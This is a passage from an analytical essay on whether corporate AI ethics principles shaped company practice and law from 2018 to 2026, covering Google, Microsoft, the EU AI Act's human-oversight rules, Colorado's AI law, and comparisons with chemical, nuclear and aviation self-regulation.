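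6. The framework states how it relates to existing law and what happens when the two conflict.

An outsider can use these criteria to judge a framework without guessing at anyone's motives. Google's principles fail the second criterion because they did not provide for outside monitoring. The EU guidelines, which appeared after Wagner wrote, do better on participation and start from the requirement that AI be lawful, but they also lack independent oversight.

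Metzinger's charge that industry used ethical debates to hold off regulation concerns motive. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reported his warning that technology companies were also paying for academic research to create an illusion of action. Klöver and Fanta give the example of an AI ethics institute in Munich that Facebook financed, and add that Metzinger accused politicians of creating the same illusion. Facebook's funding of the institute is documented, but Metzinger inferred its purpose.

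The same two journalists do report one delay. In November 2018 the EU expert group suspended its discussion of legislation because it feared the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time, and the discussion was still on hold in April 2019. Work on ethics therefore displaced work on law for several months. It is unknown whether anyone intended this, and the group still published its policy recommendations in June 2019.

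Mittelstadt made a weaker claim, which does not assume bad motives. He wrote that public commitments to ethics give policy-makers a reason not to pursue new regulation. This forestalling, in which voluntary action weakens demand for a binding law, can happen even when a company is sincere. To demonstrate it, a critic would have to identify a law that a legislature would have passed without the principles, and neither Wagner nor Mittelstadt did.

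### In defence of principles

Some defenders of principles accepted much of the practical complaint. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, called them a starting point. Principles reduce complex questions to a few ideas that people from different fields can understand, and they can form the basis for professional codes, standards and regulation. But most are too general to guide action, they conflict with one another, and different groups interpret the same words differently. The overlap between documents doesn't prove much either, since their writers may have read the same papers and copied one another. Whittlestone and colleagues thought pledges not to develop technology for autonomous weapons were specific enough to hold people to account, but this made the pledges relevant to only one sector, and many people disagreed with them.

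Whittlestone and colleagues proposed that researchers study the tensions that arise in applying principles to particular cases. A British House of Lords committee, for example, had called it unacceptable to use any AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Some programs diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but cannot give such an explanation, so people might die because of the committee's rule. When two values cannot both be satisfied, choosing between them is political and requires public debate. If they conflict only because of the limits of current technology, developers can wait or fund research that might remove the conflict.

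They also discuss DeepMind's work with the Royal Free Hospital in London, the source of the data scandal Wagner mentions, as a tension between patients' privacy and earlier diagnosis of kidney injury. That description is accurate but incomplete, because the law had already settled part of the question by requiring a legal basis for sharing the data. Analysing tensions helps an organisation that wants to act well and does not know how, but it gives no reason to comply to one that finds compliance expensive.

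In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) agreed that technology companies were using ethics as a shield, but she thought some critics had responded by trivialising moral philosophy itself. She called this "ethics bashing" and said these critics equated ethics with public relations, treated it as a rival to political organising, or dismissed it as an ivory-tower pursuit. Bietti sees ethics as a form of inquiry that helps people evaluate competing policies, including self-regulation. Green (2021) similarly argued that the real dispute is over what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it.

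This defends moral philosophy well, but it does little to defend the documents of 2018 and 2019, because a company can publish a list of values without any philosophical inquiry. It also doesn't apply to the main critics, since Metzinger is a philosopher who wanted universities to take over the debate, and Mittelstadt wrote that ethics is "a process, not a destination". Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, still describes ethics-washing as applying "a meaningless kitemark", but also warns that people who blame AI for everything overlook their own part in its faults.

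A more direct answer to the political complaint is that soft law prepares the way for hard law. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025), on the Gulf monarchies, calls such texts "proto-statutes". They familiarise companies with coming duties and train the lawyers, auditors and engineers whom a regulator will need. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) also finds that principles have contributed more successfully to regulation than to developers' daily work. On this view, the principles could have been worth writing even if Mittelstadt was right about conduct inside companies. He said they would count as a success if they led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes.

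The evidence for this view is uneven. *From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) describes the principles as a "temporary way station" to the EU's AI Act, but notes that many other governments, including Britain's, issued further non-binding papers instead of laws. Even in Europe, the order of events does not prove that the guidelines led to the Act. When the Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, two ethicists from the expert group complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The guidelines might have both delayed legislation and improved it.

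## What became of the principles in companies and in law, 2019–2026

Critics in 2019 had named three things that could give the ethics principles force: staff with the authority to apply them, independent outside checks, and law. Over the next seven years, companies tried the first two but often abandoned them when they slowed a product or embarrassed management. The companies kept many of the documents and tools their ethics staff had developed. Legislators borrowed much of the principles' wording, but the main European duties that resulted still do not apply, and Colorado repealed a comparable law before it took effect.

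### Google, 2019–2021

Google first tried outside advice. On 26 March 2019, it announced a council of eight people to consider hard cases under its AI Principles, such as facial recognition (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). The members included a privacy economist, a former American diplomat, the head of a drone company and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who also sat on the EU expert group. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

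Within a week one of the eight had declined the invitation and Google staff were petitioning against another, Time reported. The staff objected to Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. The council would have had little power anyway, because Google had chosen its members and Walker had promised that they would inform the company's work, which left Google free to ignore them.

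Google also employed its own critics. Timnit Gebru, co-author of the 2018 study of gender-recognition programs, led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020 Gebru and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases in their training text. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, and in December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her work correspondence for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its security rules by moving confidential files out of the company. Several more leaders of the department then left, according to Platformer's newsletter article *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible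 AI teams*, which describes Gebru's departure as a firing.

Whichever account is right, Google's researchers needed the company's permission to publish criticism of a technology it was developing. Brent Mittelstadt had warned in 2019 against relying on employees who risk their careers, and Gebru's case soon became the standard example. Staff at other companies later mentioned her to interviewers when they described the dangers of their own work.

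### Microsoft, 2022–2023

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI set company-wide principles and policies. The company's ethics and society team, which had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, worked with product designers to put those principles into practice. Among other methods, the team used a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product might do.

In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team to other jobs, leaving about seven people. In a recording of the meeting that Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the move by describing "very very high" pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused, though he denied that the team was going away. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft told the remaining members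 on a video call that it was eliminating their team, during a round of layoffs that affected 10,000 people.

The team had been studying the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products. In a memo about Bing Image Creator, it warned that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium could produce pictures almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. It suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees say Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without adopting the suggestion, while the company says it modified the tool to address the memo's concerns.

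Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI and said that, over six years, it had increased the number of people accountable for its principles there and in product teams, so the closure does not prove that Microsoft spent less on AI ethics. Ethics staff may achieve more inside product teams than in a central group, which was Montgomery's argument for the change. But a former employee recalled that designers used to read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies". The closed team's job was to help them apply the principles, and Mittelstadt had found that AI development lacked this kind of translation into practice.

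### Google's exclusions, 2018–2025

Google's list of applications it would not pursue affected its business for some years. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list, including the promises about weapons and surveillance. Under the replacement, Google will apply "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE (2025)). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the revision in a blog post that described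 a "global competition" for leadership in AI in a complicated geopolitical landscape (Fortune, *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025)). They also argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. When the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred it to the post, which did not mention them (Fortune (2025)).

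These reasons could justify selling AI to a democratic government's armed forces, but they do little to justify withdrawing a promise to avoid surveillance that violates international norms. The reference to human rights preserves some of the old content. However, an outsider could have compared a weapons contract with the 2018 list, whereas only Google can say whether its oversight of a project was "appropriate". Google ended the exclusions after six years and eight months, and it needed nobody else's consent to do so.

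### What responsible-AI staff reported

All these cases come from two very large companies, and journalists are more likely to hear about a dismissal than about an ethics review that went well. Interview studies reach more ordinary workplaces. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. All worked on responsible AI, the industry's usual name for putting ethics principles into practice, and 21 were based in the United States.

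Eleven of the 26 volunteered for this work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most described employers that acted only under pressure from journalists or regulators. Some used their employers' fear of this pressure by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the investigative news organisation. Volunteers had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews. A few organisations had begun to review systems before release, often because individual employees had campaigned for it. Participants at a workshop on the early results recommended that people at every level of an organisation be able to veto a product.

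Three years later, few ethics staff had gained anything like a veto. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on AI ethics in or around technology companies. Product teams were mostly friendly to them but often asked for an ethics review only when the model was already trained, and no senior manager had an incentive to delay a colleague's launch. Companies rewarded staff for revenue or user numbers, so anyone who proposed a safeguard that might reduce them had to prove that it was worth the loss. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on.

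Ethics staff got results through diplomacy. One said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Another left the company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before a launch, and he had no protection if he reported it. A director at a company that academics had criticised for racially biased algorithms said he had never needed to consult its fairness team.

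Ali and colleagues call this pattern "decoupling", a term from organisational sociology for a gap between formal policies and daily practice or results. They think "ethics washing" does not fully describe it, because their interviewees did sometimes change products. Neither study can show how common the problems were. Both recruited partly through personal referrals, and Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, though those with the most serious stories may also have had the most to lose. The two studies do establish that employers gave many participants responsibility without authority.

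### The practices that lasted

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of the whole period. It reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many developers had never tested a system for bias or heard of the software for doing so. From about 2023, more of them described regular tests, internal audits, review boards and jobs dedicated to responsible AI. They had also begun using free toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, which compare a model's results for different groups of people.

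Documentation spread furthest from its origins. A model card is a short account of a model's intended uses, test results and limitations, and a datasheet does the same for a collection of training data. Mitchell and Gebru helped invent model cards, and Gebru led the work on datasheets. Google parted ways with both women, but it still publishes model cards, as do many of its competitors, and the system cards that now accompany frontier models follow the same idea. Some employers include documentation quality in staff performance targets. Google has also published a yearly report on its responsible-AI work since 2019, and its *Progress Report* (2026) appeared a year after the company dropped the exclusions.

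It is harder to tell whether these practices made products fairer. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is practitioners' accounts of their own work. More than 120 reported that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other development. Some practitioners feared that reviews were becoming a formality. One study found that some developers ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to justify the model.

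A company can adopt any of these practices without giving up a product. A model card may record that a system works badly for some users, but it does not oblige anyone to fix the fault or delay the release. An outside council or a ban on weapons work could have lost Google business, and Microsoft's ethics team was asking for changes when the company wanted to move quickly. This would explain why the documentation lasted longer than the council, the ban and the team, although the companies gave other reasons in each case.

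Law also influenced which values received attention. Privacy came first in all four studies that asked practitioners to rank the values, which Deng and colleagues attribute to privacy regulation. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others and often traced this to EU rules. Ethics staff found that the risk of breaking a law, even one not yet in force, helped them win money and support from managers. But Australian practitioners had learned about fairness and transparency from their government's voluntary principles, so people can also learn from principles that carry no penalties. And in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where laws on privacy and discrimination already applied, companies often formally required fairness testing but did not provide the staff or expertise to do it.

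### Human oversight becomes Article 14

Of the seven requirements in the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, human oversight is the easiest to trace into law. The guidelines described three forms of it. A person could intervene in every decision ("human in the loop"), help design the system and monitor its operation ("on the loop"), or decide whether and when to use it ("in command"). The group recognised that the first was often impossible or undesirable, and said that a system with less human oversight needs more testing and stricter governance.

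In its White Paper of February 2020, the European Commission proposed to make human oversight compulsory for high-risk uses of AI. It suggested, for example, that only a person should be able to reject an application for social security benefits, that a computer might refuse a credit card if a person could review the refusal afterwards, and that a driverless car should have a stop button. The White Paper also reported that, according to organisations' feedback on the guidelines, existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

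The Commission's April 2021 proposal turned this into Article 14. Providers would have to design high-risk systems so that people could oversee them effectively during use. Those people would have to be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. If a system identified someone remotely by face or another physical feature, two people would have to confirm the match before anyone acted on it. The Commission said in its explanatory memorandum that it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the expert group's guidelines.

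Article 14 kept its number and most of its content in the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Legislators allowed exceptions to the two-person rule for police, migration and border authorities. In Article 26 they also required organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The ethics staff in the interview studies lacked such authority, but Article 26 gives it to the person who supervises a finished system, not to the employee who questions its launch. A company that breaches these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller businesses.

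The Act changed other requirements more. It treats fairness largely as a duty to examine training data for bias, and it leaves most of "societal and environmental well-being" to voluntary codes of conduct.

### The OECD's definition of AI

The OECD principles had a different sort of influence, by supplying a legal definition. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The US Congress copied this almost word for word into the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 and mainly organises federal research. The act came about 20 months after the principles and did not require companies to follow any of their values.

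The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI more loosely, as software made with any of several listed techniques, some so common that critics feared the law would cover ordinary programs. In November 2023, during the last weeks of negotiations on the AI Act, the OECD revised its own definition. Under the new version, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and may pursue implicit as well as explicit objectives. Article 3 of the Act follows this version closely. Colorado's legislators used a similar definition in 2024, and so did California's in their law on frontier models.

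Governments readily borrow definitions because adopting one doesn't commit them to a policy. Even governments that disagree about what to require of companies can save effort by sharing a definition, and spare firms that work in several countries some confusion. The borrowed definition still matters because it determines which products a law covers.

### The high-risk duties move to 2027 and 2028

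Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants or assess people's credit. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this date in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Parliament and the member states agreed, and the change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

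The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new date for stand-alone systems at 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI inside products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices or lifts, is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. A system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there under the old conditions as long as its design does not change significantly. This also covers later units of the same model if at least one unit was sold before that date.

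Legislators blamed the delay on the late arrival of both the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply and the national authorities that would supervise them. Starting on time would therefore have made compliance much more expensive. The same regulation permanently weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Companies now only have to take measures that support such knowledge. But legislators were still willing to write new prohibitions, and the regulation also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

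Counting from the publication of the guidelines on 8 April 2019, the lags are as follows.

| Rule | Place in the 2019 guidelines | Applies from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | Proposed red line, reduced to a "concern" | 2 February 2025 | 5 years 10 months |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Part of transparency | 2 August 2026 | 7 years 4 months |
| Human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems | One of the seven requirements | 2 December 2027 | 8 years 8 months |
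| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | One of the seven requirements | 2 August 2028 | 9 years 4 months |

The rule that the expert group had refused to state firmly became law first. A ban on social scoring does not need a technical standard, because an authority mainly has to decide whether someone is doing it. "Effective" oversight needs a great deal of further specification, and most of the extra years went on legislation and on the standards. (The Act's duties for general-purpose models have a separate timetable and began in August 2025.)

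### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It required those who develop or use AI systems for important decisions to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It also required yearly impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on a revision in 2025 and only delayed the law until June 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

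Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Department of Justice then challenged the law's constitutionality, and a federal court stayed its enforcement in April 2026 (Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026)). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which had passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and the 2024 law never took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the reversal to wider worries about overregulation, and links the same worries to the postponement of the EU's rules and the Trump administration's push to pre-empt state AI laws with a national rule.

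The new law covers automated technology that materially influences decisions on jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, healthcare and public services. From 1 January 2027, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), its main duties are these:

- Developers must give their customers documents on the technology's intended uses, kinds of training data and known limitations, with instructions for human review.
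- Organisations that use it must notify people when they encounter it and, within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, explain in plain language what part it played.
- People can correct false data about themselves and ask for a meaningful human review of such a decision.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Until 2030, if a violation can be corrected, companies get 60 days to do so before enforcement.

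Colorado has dropped both the duty of care and the impact assessments, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) and ArentFox Schiff's summary explain. In terms of the ethics principles, the law keeps transparency and human oversight but no longer makes companies responsible for preventing unfair results. Older laws against discrimination still apply, and the documents that the AI law still requires may help someone prove a case under them. Colorado's choice resembles the one companies made, since the surviving duties consist largely of documents and procedures. One important difference is that a person who has lost a job or a loan can now demand a review.

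### Cause, wording or delay

In Europe, there is strong evidence that the principles supplied the law's wording, since the Commission said so and anyone can compare the texts. The expert group contributed a list of what inspectors should look for, but the AI Act's system of conformity assessments, technical standards and market inspections comes from the EU's long-standing product safety law, which already governed toys and machinery.

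Whether the guidelines caused the Act is more doubtful. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for president of the Commission, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. The guidelines, then three months old, may have made this promise easier by showing that companies, academics and campaigners could agree on a list. But the EU had recently passed a major data protection law and might well have regulated AI without them. In the United States, the government endorsed the OECD principles and companies published many of their own, yet Congress passed no general law on high-risk AI, so principles were evidently not enough to produce legislation where legislators did not already want it.

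The argument that voluntary ethics delayed regulation is weakest if it depends on companies' motives. The expert group put off discussing legislation for several months while it finished the guidelines, but the omnibus delayed the stand-alone high-risk duties by 16 months. By then, opponents of early regulation were citing its cost, the missing standards and international competition. Voluntary ethics was only a small part of the official explanation. It may have mattered more in 2018 and 2019, when few governments had drafted anything.

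The principles may have slowed the law in a less deliberate way, by being vague. The expert group could agree on human oversight partly because it did not have to settle how much oversight is enough for a recruitment program or a medical device. Legislators also left much of that question open in Article 14 and passed it to the standards bodies. The standards were late, and the delay became a reason to postpone the duty. Mittelstadt had complained that AI developers lacked proven methods, and seven years later the EU was still waiting for some of them.

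## What the first round predicts for later voluntary commitments

The history of the ethics principles suggests five predictions about later voluntary commitments, and each is specific enough to prove false.

1. The texts will be too vague to breach. Most ethics principles named a value and left its meaning open, so outsiders could seldom show that a company had broken one. The prediction fails if most of the new promises state an action, what triggers it and when it is due, so that people with no stake in a dispute could agree on whether a company had complied. One or two precise sentences in a long document would not be enough.
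2. Companies will reinterpret or withdraw promises that become expensive, as Google did with its exclusion of weapons. The best counter-evidence would be a company that held back a profitable model, or turned down a contract, because of a promise that its rivals had not made. Keeping a promise that costs nothing proves little. Some revisions are also harmless, since companies learn from experience. A revision supports the prediction if it lowers a requirement that was about to cost the company something.
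3. Staff who enforce the promises will lose conflicts with product goals. Documented cases in which safety staff stopped or delayed a launch that product managers wanted, and kept their authority afterwards, would count against this. Few such cases would reach the press, so their absence there proves little.
4. Companies will offer pledges in place of law. Critics made this charge in 2018 and 2019 but never identified a law that the principles had stopped, so it has the weakest support of the five. It would be wrong if companies that had made pledges then backed binding rules at least as strict. Backing a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws would not count.
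5. Law will come after public incidents, borrow the pledges' wording, and take effect late or in a weaker form. Europe's AI Act supports the parts about wording and delay. The part about incidents rests more on the history of medicine, since no single disaster prompted the Act. Legislators could disprove one part without the others, by acting before any serious harm, writing their own tests or keeping to their timetable. The European rules that grew out of the 2019 guidelines have lags of almost six to more than nine years, so duties in force within three years of the pledges would be clearly faster.

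The first two predictions conflict somewhat, because a company has no need to withdraw a promise too vague to constrain it. They are best understood as applying to different promises. A precise promise avoids the vagueness described in the first prediction, but the company is more likely to withdraw it, as the second predicts.

### Chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

AI companies may have behaved as they did for reasons specific to their industry. Older industries have also promised to control their own risks, and researchers have had longer to study the results.

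In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most Americans did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, introduced Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but let companies choose their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000), so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

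Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, and a member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules often restrict the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and scored each facility by how far its emissions departed from their estimate of what was normal for its size and branch of the industry. They then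 compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members.

In the main analysis, the members improved more slowly than other firms. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms had joined or left. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not help and weaker evidence that it did harm. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among the non-members.

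King and Lenox explain the result by opportunism. Members had been dirtier than comparable firms at the start, and a badge that outsiders could not check gave them some cover. This combines adverse selection, in which the firms with the most to hide have the most reason to join, with moral hazard, in which a firm can relax once it has joined. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, since every firm benefits from the industry's better reputation whether or not it helped to improve it. King and Lenox also acknowledge a more innocent explanation. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990 than they were and left them less room to improve.

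The study also measured routine pollution rather than accidents, although an accident had done much to prompt the programme. Accidents were too rare to show much about any one firm. Anyone judging the frontier commitments by counting catastrophes would have the same difficulty.

The chemical industry eventually tightened the programme. By October 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. King and Lenox could do that research only because a law had forced the companies to publish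 their emissions.

American nuclear operators had a better record. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every plant. James Ellis, who used to run INPO, attributes its success partly to numerical grades, pressure from other companies and the effect of its assessments on insurance rates. Chief executives are "really challenged by their peers" over their plants' results, an executive at one operator said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

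Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, trace this pressure to the industry's economics. Utilities can generate electricity in other ways, so one bad accident could lead the public to give up nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, the chief executive of Detroit Edison told his colleagues, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Government agencies also regulated the operators' revenues, which limited what a company could gain by taking risks. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, where firms had less reason to police one another because governments considered the financial sector essential and would not let it close.

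The operators also had money at stake in one another's plants, because the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, requires them all to contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own insurance covers. The commentator Jack Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and adds that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant, also backed up INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

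Taylor and Wolak found no major accident at an American plant after Three Mile Island. The plants also became more reliable, producing almost 91 per cent of their maximum possible output in 2010, compared with less than half in the early 1970s. But every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and better equipment or management may explain part of the gain. The regulator was also not always as formidable as this account implies. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the watchdog group POGO accused the NRC of yielding to industry pressure and quoted an NRC official who said the same. The NRC and INPO still work closely together, and jointly produced the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

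Aviation is another favourable case. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) conclude in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry consortia were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and draw lessons for similar groups of AI companies. Peter Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that airlines adopted safety practices through their associations before the US government turned them into rules. But airlines had decades to do this, and they now work under a regulator that licenses pilots and can ground aircraft. Aviation is therefore better evidence for using voluntary schemes alongside a regulator than for using them instead of one.

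| | Ethics principles | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Bad publicity | Expulsion, in theory | Low grades, dearer insurance, referral to the regulator |
| Inspection | None in most cases | Self-assessment | Visits by experienced plant operators |
| Shared liability | None | Shared reputation only | Contributions to the cost of other operators' accidents |
| Regulator behind the scheme | None for most uses of AI | A federal agency that published emissions but did not enforce the codes | A commission that could close plants |

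INPO had all four advantages, so we can't tell from its record which mattered most. King and Lenox suggest that the essential element is explicit sanctions administered by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and gain nothing by protecting it. Bryden et al. (2012) reached a similar conclusion in a British literature review of voluntary agreements between governments and business. They recommend ambitious, clearly defined targets and independent verification, and find that some of the most effective agreements are hardly voluntary, because companies are substantially worse off if they stay out or fail to comply.

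Other industries cannot easily copy INPO. After the 2010 oil spill, the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill recommended a similar institute for oil companies but thought that their fragmented industry would require a different design, Petroleum News reported. The commission wrote in *Safety is not proprietary*, its report's chapter on the industry, that government oversight must accompany the industry's own reforms.

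### How a promise can forestall a law

The fourth prediction needs a mechanism to explain why people who want a law would settle for less. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) provides one in a three-stage economic model. Companies first choose how much to restrain themselves. Consumers see this and decide whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for a law, which the companies would lobby against. The companies then produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result. Because they can foresee the second stage, companies may restrain themselves just enough in the first to make a campaign not worth its cost to consumers.

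A simple example shows how this works. Suppose that a law would raise the public's protection from its present level, *x*, to 10. Each unit of protection is worth 3 to campaigners, and a campaign, which would certainly succeed, costs them 12. They will campaign only if

3 × (10 − *x*) > 12, which means only if *x* is below 6.

If the companies do nothing, *x* is 0 and a law is worth 30, leaving the campaigners with 18 after their costs. If the companies voluntarily provide 6 units, a law would add only 4 more, worth 12. That would just cover the cost of the campaign, so the campaigners don't campaign. They are no worse off, because 6 units are also worth 18 to them, and the companies avoid providing the last 4. People who would have benefited from the law without helping to pay for the campaign do lose, since they get 6 units when they might have had 10. The original model leaves such people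 out by treating all consumers alike.

The cost of a campaign determines how much companies offer. If it rose to 30 in the example, campaigners would not act even if the companies did nothing. If it fell to 3, the companies would have to provide 9 units to prevent a law, and might prefer to fight. In the full model, the strength of the law also depends on how hard each side lobbies. Maxwell and colleagues show that consumers still gain from voluntary restraint, as long as one side's lobbying does not greatly change the effect of the other's.

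That reassuring result depends on companies delivering what they promise. Suppose they promise 6 units of protection and deliver 2. Campaigners who believe the promise don't campaign, and they get only those 2 units, worth 6. If they knew the truth, they would campaign for a law, which would add 8 units worth 24 at a cost of 12 and leave them with 18. The broken promise therefore prevents a campaign only while campaigners can't see what the companies deliver. Even if they find out later, the delay has left them worse off, and the companies may have become better at lobbying in the meantime. If that raised the cost of a campaign above 24, campaigning would no longer be worthwhile and protection would stay at 2 units.

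Maxwell and colleagues assumed that the restraint was binding, for example because a company had built it into its factories. In a note to their 1998 draft, they wrote that a non-binding one "has no commitment value". A safety policy that a company can revise whenever it likes is much closer to a non-binding restraint. But Glachant, in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, finds that unenforceable agreements can still do better than legislation if lobbying would badly weaken the law and both company and regulator care enough about the future. Presumably a patient company keeps its word because it would otherwise face a law later, so the threat of legislation has to remain credible after the company has made its promise.

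There is some evidence for each half of the theory. Maxwell and colleagues found that between 1987 and 1992 factories released fewer toxic chemicals, relative to the value of their goods, in American states with more members of conservation groups per head. These chemicals were largely unregulated, which suggests that companies restrained themselves where they feared a campaign, but does not prove that their restraint prevented any laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this second half with experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, most of all when every company in the industry had joined. People may react differently to the risk of a catastrophe than to pollution, but the finding is a reason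 to watch legislators after most of the leading AI companies sign the same text.

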